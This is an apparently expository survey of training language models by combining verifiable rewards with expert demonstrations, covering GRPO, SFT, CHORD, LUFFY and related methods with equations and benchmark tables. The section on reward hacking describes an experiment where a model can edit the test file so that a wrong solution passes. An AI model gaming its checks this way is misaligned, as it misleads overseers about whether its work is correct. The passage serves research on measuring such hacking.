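# Combining verifiable rewards with expert demonstrations for training on hard-to-score tasks

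## What can be checked, what can be shown, and why neither is enough

To train a pretrained language model further for particular tasks, developers need information about what makes an output good. They commonly get it from automatic checks, such as unit tests that run a program and compare its results with the expected ones, or from examples produced by people who know the task. Each source has its own training method. A check may be enough for arithmetic exercises with a single right answer, but for much of the work people want from these models, it covers only part of what makes an output good.

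### One bug, two patches

Suppose a short program has a bug and there are two proposed fixes. One rewrites the whole function and passes every test. The other changes a line or two and looks like something a colleague might have sent, but it fails. A programmer who has to maintain the code has reason to dislike both.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained to fix buggy Python programs. The data were 22,000 programming competition submissions, each with a problem statement, unit tests and a human-written fix. The copy trained on test results produced programs that passed more often, but it tended to rewrite them from scratch despite instructions not to. The copy trained on the human fixes made small edits and often left the program broken.

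One program from the paper's appendix shows how a small patch goes wrong. Its second line reads in a list of numbers, calls `.sort()` on it, and stores the result. In Python, `.sort()` rearranges a list in place and returns nothing, so the program stores nothing. Further down, the program uses `^`, a bitwise operation in Python, where its author evidently wanted a power. The model trained on human fixes changed `^` to `**`, tidied the layout, and left the `.sort()` line alone. The patch looks sensible and the program still crashes. (The rewrite printed next to it fails as well. Starting over raised the pass rate across many programs, which guarantees nothing about any one of them.)

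The unit tests here are a *verifier*, a procedure that scores an output automatically. The human fix is a *demonstration*, an example output for a prompt. Strictly, human experts write the demonstrations, but in many experiments a stronger model does, and the difference matters when reading the results. Bug fixing is a *hard-to-score task* because no automatic check covers everything that makes an output good. Such a task can still have good checks. Competition problems, for example, come with good tests, but those tests don't measure whether anyone would want to merge the patch.

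### Training on demonstrations

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces output $y$ when given prompt $x$. Seen this way, as a distribution over outputs, the model in training is the *policy*. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with demonstrated outputs and adjusts the parameters to make those outputs more probable:

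$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The second expression treats SFT as a long series of next-token predictions, since a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model is given the expert's text so far and scored on the probability it assigns to the expert's next token.

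### Training on a verifier's score

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) has no need of an expert's text. The policy writes its own outputs, the verifier scores each one, and training raises the expected score:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right], \qquad r(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verifier accepts } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

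Running a test suite isn't something one can differentiate, so the algorithm has to turn scores into updates by another route. The usual one is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning with a 7B model. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Each output then receives an *advantage*:

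$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every token in the output gets the same advantage.

Suppose the policy writes eight patches for one bug and two pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing patch gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failing patch gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. If only one patch had passed, it would have received about +2.65, so a rare success moves the model more than a common one. If all eight pass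 or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies on verifier errors, note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Some recipes discard them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect output. Other variants, including the one Damani and colleagues used, skip the division by the standard deviation, which would leave advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

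Most descriptions of RLVR include one more term, the *KL penalty*. It is a cost on the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

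The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. GRPO estimates the drift at each token as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.19 when the policy's is twice the reference model's, and about 1.4 when it is ten times as large.

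*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the penalty to limit overoptimization, where a policy raises a score so far that the score stops tracking quality. Verifiers don't remove that problem. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, reports that with lower $\beta$ the policy moved further from its starting point and, in most runs, its average benchmark score fell. Others think the penalty does more harm than good. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, describes a coefficient of only 0.001 and a reference model that was replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but set no fixed limit on it.

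Damani and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is a weak tool for preserving style, because it applies to token probabilities while the properties people care about belong to whole outputs. Even if the policy is first trained with SFT on expert work and then penalized for diverging from that starting point, an output can reuse the expert's tokens and local patterns almost throughout and still do something no expert would do.

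### Whose outputs the model learns from

*DeepSeekMath* points out that SFT and GRPO both update the model along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ for some output, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in GRPO it depends mainly on the advantage, so it can be large, small or negative. The other difference is the source of the output, which is an expert demonstration in SFT and a sample from the model in GRPO.

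Training is *on-policy* when the outputs come from the current policy, and *off-policy* when they come from anywhere else: a human, another model, or an older version of the same one. SFT on demonstrations is off-policy. GRPO is on-policy or close to it. Developers often sample a big batch and then make several updates from it, so the later updates use slightly stale outputs. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each output by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips that ratio so that no single output can drag the policy too far:

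$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* has a fairly clean test, on a 1.3B model, of whether the source of the outputs matters by itself. In one arm, the developers sampled solutions from the model as it stood after SFT, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned on them. In the other, on-policy arm, they did the same but sampled from the policy as it changed during training. Both arms used the same filter, and no human wrote any of the solutions. The two arms scored about the same early in training, when the policy was still close to where it started, but the on-policy arm later did clearly better on both benchmarks.

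There is an older argument for why off-policy imitation struggles. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell gave it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), for any learner that acts in a sequence of steps. During training the learner only ever sees situations that the expert got into. At test time it has to continue from its own previous steps. As soon as it makes a mistake it may be somewhere the expert never was, with nothing to imitate, and so it makes another. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the standard bound: a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step can lose up to roughly

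$$\min\{H,\; \epsilon H^2\}$$

over $H$ steps, compared with the expert. There are $H$ places for the first mistake to fall, and each can spoil everything after it, which is where the square comes from. Put in numbers: with an error rate of one in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, one would expect about 0.1 mistakes if each stayed isolated, but the bound allows a loss of 100 steps.

That is a worst case, and writing prose is more forgiving than driving a car because most departures from an expert's wording do no harm. Still, when Damani and colleagues ran SFT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with human-written stories from Reddit, the model's stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. They attributed this to compounding errors, which is plausible, but they didn't isolate the cause.

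One remedy is to keep consulting the expert during training. The learner acts, and the expert shows what to do in the situations it reaches, including those caused by its own mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes this setting as online imitation learning. Consulting human experts is expensive, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case even this method cannot beat the $H^2$ barrier. Reinforcement learning with a verifier provides feedback on the model's own outputs without an expert. It also gives the policy practice at recovering from mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model that learned to re-examine its steps and try alternatives without demonstrations of either.

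### Whether it works, and how

A verifier's score shows only whether an output passed. If one of the two passing patches in the earlier group of eight changes a single line and the other replaces the whole function, both get +1.73. The one-line fix gets no extra reward, so if rewriting succeeds more often, training pushes the policy toward rewriting. All six failures get −0.58, whether a patch misses one edge case or doesn't run at all.

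This also applies to larger models and to tasks other than competition code. DeepSeek's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real GitHub issues, where the goal was for the corrected code to pass all the unit tests. The company also trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of its large base model, on rule-based rewards for correct answers and format, with no SFT. The model became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. No part of the reward depended on the language. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

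Properties that the check doesn't measure can change unintentionally. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct skipped 2,492, while a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning skipped 63. Accuracy was essentially the same (17.4% and 17.1%) on the questions that all the compared models attempted, so most of the change was in how often the models guessed. But a third 32B model, whose only reasoning training was SFT on reasoning traces, skipped just 76, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is not the only kind of training that can make a model skip fewer questions.

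Demonstrations have the opposite gap. They show how an expert does the job, down to the size of the edit and the names of the variables, but leave correctness implicit. Nothing in a human fix marks which token repaired the program. The SFT objective treats the token that moves `.sort()` to its own line as one term in a sum, just like the closing parentheses. A model can match the expert everywhere else, satisfy most of the objective, and still produce a program that crashes. Damani and colleagues likewise conclude from their bug-fixing runs that small edits are visible in the demonstrations and easy to copy, while correctness has to be inferred.

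### When the score and the goal come apart

The score that training maximizes is the *proxy reward*. A *gold reward* is a more trusted score that researchers keep out of training and use only to check the proxy. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the quality it stands for. Damani and colleagues measure it as the average gap between the two:

$$\text{Hack rate}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) - R_{\text{gold}}(x,y)\right]$$

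One experiment uses arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both its solution and the test file. The proxy reward depends on whether the solution passes the returned test file, which the model can alter, and the gold reward depends on whether it passes the original. A model that edits the test file so that a wrong solution passes earns the proxy reward but not the gold reward.

By this definition, the rewritten function from the start is not reward hacking if it really works, because the unit tests are a proxy for working code. Its flaw is in something the tests were never meant to measure. A stricter test suite helps against cheating by reducing false positives (bad outputs that the verifier accepts), but it does nothing about a correct but unwelcome rewrite. A gold reward also has limits. Gupta and Joshi observe that the intended reward is already a choice, since if one wants valid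 reasoning, a right answer reached by faulty steps counts as an error. A trustworthy gold reward for the arithmetic puzzles takes only a few lines of code, but one for a patch would have to include the opinion of whoever maintains the project.

### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

The practice of training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning goes back at least to InstructGPT, the models that Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 1.3B, 6B and 175B sizes. Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, the team ran SFT on them, and PPO then optimized the policy against a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings of outputs. People preferred the 1.3B result to the original 175B GPT-3. *Tulu 3*, which Gupta and Joshi credit with the term RLVR, kept the reinforcement learning objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, using roughly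 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. The 8B model improved only modestly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70B model stayed at 93.5%. *DeepSeek-R1* then reported much larger gains from verifiable rewards without demonstrations, with R1-Zero rising from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. For the finished model, however, DeepSeek put demonstrations back in at the start of training. There were "thousands" of them by the company's own account, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the field, gives more than 100,000. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, a filter kept those with correct answers and readable formatting, and human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote the reasoning in a more natural style, so the demonstrations were not expert work in the ordinary sense.

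## Using demonstrations as training data before and during reinforcement learning

The simplest way to combine demonstrations with verifiable rewards is DeepSeek's recipe for R1. It trains the model on the demonstrations with SFT, then switches to GRPO with verifiable rewards and stops using the demonstrations. Other methods keep using them during reinforcement learning. These methods can add a second loss term for the demonstrations, include them in the GRPO group, use part of a demonstration as the opening of an answer, or put demonstrations in the prompt as worked examples.

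### SFT first, RLVR second

Running SFT before RL requires choosing when to stop SFT. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems and measured accuracy during training. Accuracy fell during the first few passes over the data, rose above its starting level, and then slipped a little. They attribute the initial fall to the model losing its own way of solving problems before it has learned R1's, which is very different (R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens and Qwen's 659). They attribute the rise to the model adapting to R1's approach, and the later decline to overfitting and a loss of variety in its outputs. Less varied outputs are a poor starting point for GRPO, which learns only from differences between the outputs in a group.

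They then started GRPO from two points on this curve, one after a single pass of SFT and the other at the checkpoint with the best test score from a search over learning rates and training lengths. Selecting on test score somewhat inflates the second checkpoint's results. For mathematics, they used 5,000 R1 solutions for SFT and 20,000 other problems for reinforcement learning. They repeated the comparison on tool use, where the model has to write correct function calls, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 500 R1 demonstrations and 5,000 reinforcement learning tasks. In the table, AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions and all figures are percentages. The last three rows show methods described below.

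| Training | AMC | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 6.7 | 46.2 |
| SFT, one pass | 42.5 | 7.8 | 34.0 |
| SFT, best checkpoint | 55.9 | 15.2 | 69.8 |
| GRPO only | 52.1 | 8.5 | 77.1 |
| SFT (one pass), then GRPO | 52.5 | 11.6 | 77.2 |
| SFT (best), then GRPO | 58.4 | 16.3 | 76.1 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, decaying weight | 60.8 | 17.9 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 | 17.2 | 78.5 |

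On AIME 2025, GRPO alone added about two points, and GRPO after the longer SFT added almost ten. On tool use, running SFT first made almost no difference, and starting from the stronger SFT checkpoint gave slightly worse results. Zhang and colleagues point out that long reasoning helps in mathematics but can interfere with function calls. In line with this, GRPO alone lengthened the mathematics answers from 659 tokens to 1,423 and shortened the tool-use answers from 147 to 118.

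A weaker model may not be able to use the demonstrations at all. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same 5,000 solutions, its AMC score dropped from 33.1% to 22.5%. GRPO then raised it to 36.2%, below the 39.1% that GRPO reached alone. How closely the expert's style matches the model's also matters. On tool use, they replaced R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker expert whose answers look more like Llama's, and the score for SFT followed by GRPO rose from 76.1% to 77.7%.

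### One loss with a moving weight

CHORD, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, removes the switch between stages. Every update uses both losses, and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportion:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

SFT followed by GRPO is the special case in which $\lambda$ is 1 for a while and then drops to 0. CHORD lowers $\lambda$ gradually, in one set of runs from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. The two losses can use different problems, so an expert doesn't need to solve every problem the policy is trained on.

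Compared with the two-stage run that was better at mathematics, the model trained with the decaying weight scored 2.4 points higher on AMC and 1.6 points higher on AIME 2025. The AIME gain is only about half a problem on a 30-problem exam, although the scores are averages over 32 attempts. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the same model scored 8 points lower than the two-stage run (43.3% against 51.3%).

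The schedule still needs tuning. Every constant weight that Zhang and colleagues tried did worse than the decaying one, and a weight as low as 0.02 gave no significant improvement over GRPO alone. They also tried setting $\lambda$ to a threshold minus the current average reward (or to zero if that is negative), so that imitation fades as the policy improves. The tool-use score was 78.1% with a threshold of 0.5 but 75.6% with a threshold of 0.7, which was worse than using no demonstrations.

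Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, drop the separate reinforcement learning loss altogether. They build on an objective called MaxRL, whose gradient is the same as that of SFT on the model's own successful outputs. The policy samples several outputs for a prompt. Failures get weight 0, and each success gets weight $1/\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the fraction that passed, so two passes out of eight get a weight of 4 each. Pretraining text, demonstrations and successful samples can then all go through one loss:

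$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\lambda_{s,t}$ is the share of source $s$ at step $t$, and training in stages gives one source at a time the whole share. They tested this on a 124M-parameter model trained from scratch on reasoning puzzles, with worked solutions from an automatic oracle. For the same total compute, overlapping the sources gave higher accuracy than separate stages. The model is very small, and no human expert was involved. The formula also shows a limitation, which is that the reinforcement learning source contributes nothing for a prompt if every sample for that prompt fails.

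### An expert output in the group

GRPO has the same limitation. When all eight of the policy's patches for a bug fail, every advantage is 0, so the bug contributes no gradient until the policy happens to fix it. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Now put an expert's patch into the group as a ninth output. It passes the tests, so its reward is 1:

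$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.111, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{8}{9}} \approx 0.314$$

$$A_{\text{expert}} = \frac{1-0.111}{0.314} \approx +2.83, \qquad A_{\text{policy}} = \frac{0-0.111}{0.314} \approx -0.35$$

The update makes the expert's patch more probable and each of the eight failures slightly less probable. As the policy improves, the expert's influence shrinks without a schedule. If four of the policy's eight patches pass, the expert's advantage is about 0.89, and if all eight pass, it is zero. This works only if the verifier accepts the expert's patch. If the verifier wrongly rejects the patch (a false negative), all nine rewards in the group are zero and the policy still learns nothing from the bug.

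*LUFFY* is a method that works this way. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), where it first appears, uses reasoning traces from a stronger model such as DeepSeek-R1 as the expert outputs. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduces it as a baseline with groups of eight, one expert trace and seven samples from the policy, and no KL penalty. The objective has one part for each kind of output:

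$$\frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{expert}}\sum_t f\big(\pi_\theta(y_{j,t}\mid x, y_{j,<t})\big)A_j \;+ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{policy}}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right]$$

In the first part, the function $f$ replaces a correction that is hard to compute for expert text. The second part is ordinary GRPO, applied token by token, and $Z$ normalizes for length.

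### Correcting for text the policy didn't write

The ratio in GRPO assumes that the old policy wrote the text. For an expert's token, the expert's probability belongs in the denominator instead:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

*Beyond Where to Look* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this ratio to stronger models' traces for questions about images. It also gives extra weight to the tokens that the policy most underrates compared with the stronger model. A human expert has no token probabilities, and even a model's probabilities may be unusable if it splits text into tokens differently from the policy. According to Zhang and colleagues, the common shortcut is to set the denominator to 1, as if the expert would always have written exactly this text.

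With that shortcut, the ratio is the policy's own probability $p$ for the expert's token, so the tokens the policy would never have written hardly count. Those may well be the tokens that matter, since most of a correct fix for the earlier `.sort()` bug would be code the model was going to write anyway. LUFFY uses a function with a different shape, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives as $f(p) = p/(p+0.1)$. CHORD's second variant keeps the SFT loss but multiplies each token's term by $p(1-p)$.

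The next table compares how strongly each rule pushes up the log-probability of an expert token, before multiplying by any advantage or overall weight. The LUFFY figures come from the derivative of $f$ with respect to $\log p$, which is $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$.

| Policy's probability for the token | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio with denominator 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
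| LUFFY | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| CHORD, token weights | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Zhang and colleagues tracked how the first two rules affect the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. Mixing plain SFT into GRPO raised entropy sharply because the R1 data disrupted the model's existing patterns. The ratio made entropy collapse because it mostly reinforced what the model already preferred. Their $p(1-p)$ weighting avoids both problems and worked with a constant $\lambda$ of 0.1, so it needs no decay schedule. They also tested a rule that gives the most weight to the least probable tokens. In those shorter runs, AMC accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for GRPO alone. Evidently, improbable tokens carry information, but an instruction-tuned 7B model can absorb only a limited amount of it at once.

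In their comparison, LUFFY clearly beat GRPO on AIME 2025 (14.3% against 8.5%) and barely beat it on AMC. It did not beat GRPO on tool use, even with ten times as many tool-use demonstrations as CHORD had. They attribute this partly to LUFFY's design, which starts from a base model with no settled way of answering, while the models they trained already had one.

### Labels in place of reasoning traces

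*ViSurf* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models that work with images, and the extra member of the group is the dataset's own label, such as an object's coordinates. One task is to outline the object a phrase describes, but sometimes that object isn't in the picture. The RLVR model, built on Qwen2.5-VL, never recognized this. It always drew an outline, so no sample earned the reward for saying that nothing was there. The SFT model recognized missing objects only 3.3% of the time, up from 1.8% before training.

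The advantages are computed as in the patch example. Liu and colleagues show that the gradient then splits into the usual RLVR term and an SFT term with coefficient $A_y/(G+1)$, where $A_y$ is the label's advantage and $G$ is the number of policy samples. For the nine patches, the coefficient is 2.83/9, or about 0.31. Adding a demonstration to the group therefore amounts to SFT with a weight that depends on how badly the policy did on that prompt.

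Liu and colleagues handle the off-policy problem by treating the label as if the policy had written it, and they reformat the labels, down to the spaces after punctuation, to make that assumption more accurate. If the policy's best sample scores at least as high as the label, they also raise the label's reward to match that sample's. According to the paper, this makes the label's advantage zero, but under its formula that happens only when all the samples tie. The rule does prevent the label from getting a negative advantage, which would push the policy away from a correct answer. They report that the full method beat SFT, RLVR and the two in sequence on benchmarks that ranged from skin lesions to mathematics with figures.

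### Letting the policy finish what the expert began

The training program can also start an answer with the opening of an expert demonstration and have the policy complete it. The verifier then scores the result. On a hard problem, eight attempts to complete a partial solution are more likely to include a success than eight attempts from scratch, and a success among failures gives the policy a difference in reward to learn from.

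*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) introduces this method as Prefix-RFT and reports that it helps models solve problems that reinforcement learning alone could not teach them. The results held across several model sizes and demonstrations of varying quality. Most experiments use reasoning problems with reliable answer checks, and some use code generation. The paper leaves open-ended writing and noisy rewards to future work.

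*UFT* (2025) adds an SFT term for the part that the expert wrote. If the expert supplies the first $l$ steps $y^*_1,\dots,y^*_l$ and the policy writes the rest, the objective is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_{h>l}\text{KL}_h\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \;+\; \beta\sum_{h\le l}\log\pi_\theta\big(y^*_h\mid x,y^*_{<h}\big)\right]$$

The KL penalty covers only the policy's own steps. With no hint ($l=0$), the last sum disappears and plain reinforcement learning remains. During training, UFT hides more and more of the demonstration's end, until the policy solves problems without a hint. The argument for including the last sum is that a hint makes correct solutions more frequent but teaches the model new knowledge inefficiently. With the sum included, UFT matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning on small models.

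Practice of this kind starts from points the expert reached, so it still leaves the problem of teaching a model to recover from its own mistakes. In *Recycling Failures*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the model's failed solutions instead. They use a second model to score each step of a failed solution and keep everything before the first step that scores below 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 then continues from there, and the repaired solution joins the group. They skip groups with only one failure, since repairing it would leave only successes and every advantage would be zero again. In mathematics experiments with policies from 1.5B to 8B parameters, they report outputs that were 13.5% more diverse than GRPO's. The method is close to the online imitation learning described earlier, except that R1 can be available throughout training, which a panel of senior programmers probably can't.

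### Examples in the prompt, then fewer of them

Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, leave the loss and the group alone and change the prompt. They keep a small bank of solved examples. For each training problem the program draws a random number and, with probability $p_t$, puts two examples from the bank in front of the problem. The policy answers, the verifier scores the answer, and the update proceeds as usual. The probability falls in a straight line over $T$ steps:

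$$p_t = p_{\text{start}} + \frac{t-1}{T-1}\,(p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}})$$

The probability that a problem comes with expert examples starts at 0.5 and falls to 0, so about a quarter of the problems still have examples halfway through training and none do by the end. The policy writes every token it trains on, so the expert text needs no off-policy correction.

Their first tests use five kinds of generated puzzle, with 3B models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each bank holds 20 problems, with reasoning written by GPT-5.2. The method beat plain GRPO in all ten pairings of model and puzzle, by 1.3 to 22.3 points. The largest gain was in sorting words with Qwen, where the score rose from 53.3% to 75.7%. The method is less dependable with RLOO, a relative of GRPO. It raised Qwen's scores on three puzzles by 26 to 47 points but lowered them on the other two, with matrix manipulation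 dropping from 8.7% to 1.7%.

Their other test is closer to real work. Q is a terse programming language for financial databases, with little public code to learn from. Agashe and colleagues trained a 7B model that had already seen Q in pretraining, and gave it a bank of 50 verified programs without any reasoning. Their method solved 26.3% of the held-out problems, compared with 5.0% for plain GRPO. With plain GRPO, the model mostly learned to write valid Q (89.1% of outputs, compared with 80.9% when trained with the examples), probably helped by a reward that gave partial credit for each test passed. Before training, putting the same kind of examples in the prompt raised the success rate only from 0.0% to 0.4%, so a few early successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. A few human experts could also supply 50 programs, whereas SFT on mathematics tends to use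 thousands of long traces.

### What carries over to human experts

Apart from the Q programs and the image labels, the demonstrations in these experiments come mainly from stronger models, and most of the problems have answers that can be checked. Nearly all of these methods phase out the demonstrations during training, which makes sense for such problems because the verifier checks what matters. On a hard-to-score task, phasing them out would leave the end of training dependent on a verifier that checks only part of what matters.

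Answer lengths in the CHORD experiments suggest that reinforcement learning could remove habits learned from demonstrations. After one pass of SFT on R1's solutions, Qwen's mathematics answers averaged 9,966 tokens. GRPO cut that to 1,322, close to the 1,423 of the model that had never seen a demonstration. The extra length was no loss, but training could remove a maintainer's habit of making small edits in the same way. A KL penalty, which these runs omit, might not have helped much, since it preserves human-like output poorly. CHORD's token weights have a similar drawback, because Zhang and colleagues designed them to protect the model's own style from the expert's, and teaching the expert's style is a large part of the purpose of demonstrations in bug fixing.

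Zhang and colleagues also ran one test in which another language model, rather than a deterministic check, graded answers to medical questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.8 with GRPO alone and 81.3 with CHORD's token weights, using a published set of medical reasoning traces as demonstrations. The gain is encouraging, but some of it may come from the grader favoring long answers, since the CHORD answers averaged 1,128 tokens, compared with 685 for GRPO alone and 550 in the demonstrations.

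Human experts also tend to provide the result without the reasoning. A merged patch doesn't include the wrong guesses that came before it. This causes problems in nearly every method above when the policy reasons before it answers. SFT on bare patches teaches the policy to skip the reasoning, and so does giving a bare patch an advantage of +2.83. The first half of a one-line fix is also a weak hint. Liu and colleagues, whose labels also lack reasoning, give the label no credit for reasoning format, so the only reasoning that gets rewarded comes from the policy's own samples. Another option is to keep the expert's answer out of the training text and use it only to score the policy, as methods with learned rewards do. A third is to have a model write the missing reasoning afterwards.

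### SIMA 2: from human play to checkable tasks

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) took that last route on a large scale, with actual human demonstrations. SIMA 2 is an agent that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Without further training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the team's automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, so reinforcement learning alone would have had few successes to learn from.

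Most of the training data by volume is recorded human play. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others played in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so each instruction came before the action. None of these recordings contain the player's reasoning. For a relatively small set of successful examples, Gemini Pro wrote plausible reasoning and dialogue to fit what was on the screen and what the player did. The team ran SFT on all of this, mixed with ordinary Gemini pretraining data to preserve the model's other abilities.

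Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came next, and the human players helped build the tasks for it. Each task consists of a saved game state, an instruction, and a function that checks whether the agent has succeeded. The team asked people to explore from random game states and suggest things one could do there. It also ran the checking functions over all the recorded human play, which had already been used for imitation, to find moments when a player reached a goal. It paired each moment with a nearby game state to make a new task. Finally, it discarded tasks that a human could not finish in the time allowed.

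The finished agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came near human performance on the games it trained on. That comparison reflects a new base model, added reasoning and reinforcement learning combined, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Training also lowered the score on AIME mathematics, which was 25.5% below the original Gemini model's after SFT and 15.4% below it after reinforcement learning. On graduate-level science questions, the score was 16.3% lower after SFT and 19.5% lower after reinforcement learning. SIMA Team call the regression minor, which seems to understate the drop in mathematics.

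The team's automatic evaluations in commercial games are narrow, and mostly detect on-screen text or pixel colours. Because the right words could appear briefly by accident, some tasks require the message to stay up for several seconds, and others require the agent to stop moving once it is done. Where an automatic check was hard to write, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had done what it was told.

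## Turning expert answers into a reward when there is no verifier

Using expert answers only to score the policy's outputs makes reinforcement learning possible on tasks such as poetry, which have many good examples but no verifier. The difficulty is turning a collection of good poems into a score for a new one.

### Learning a reward from behavior

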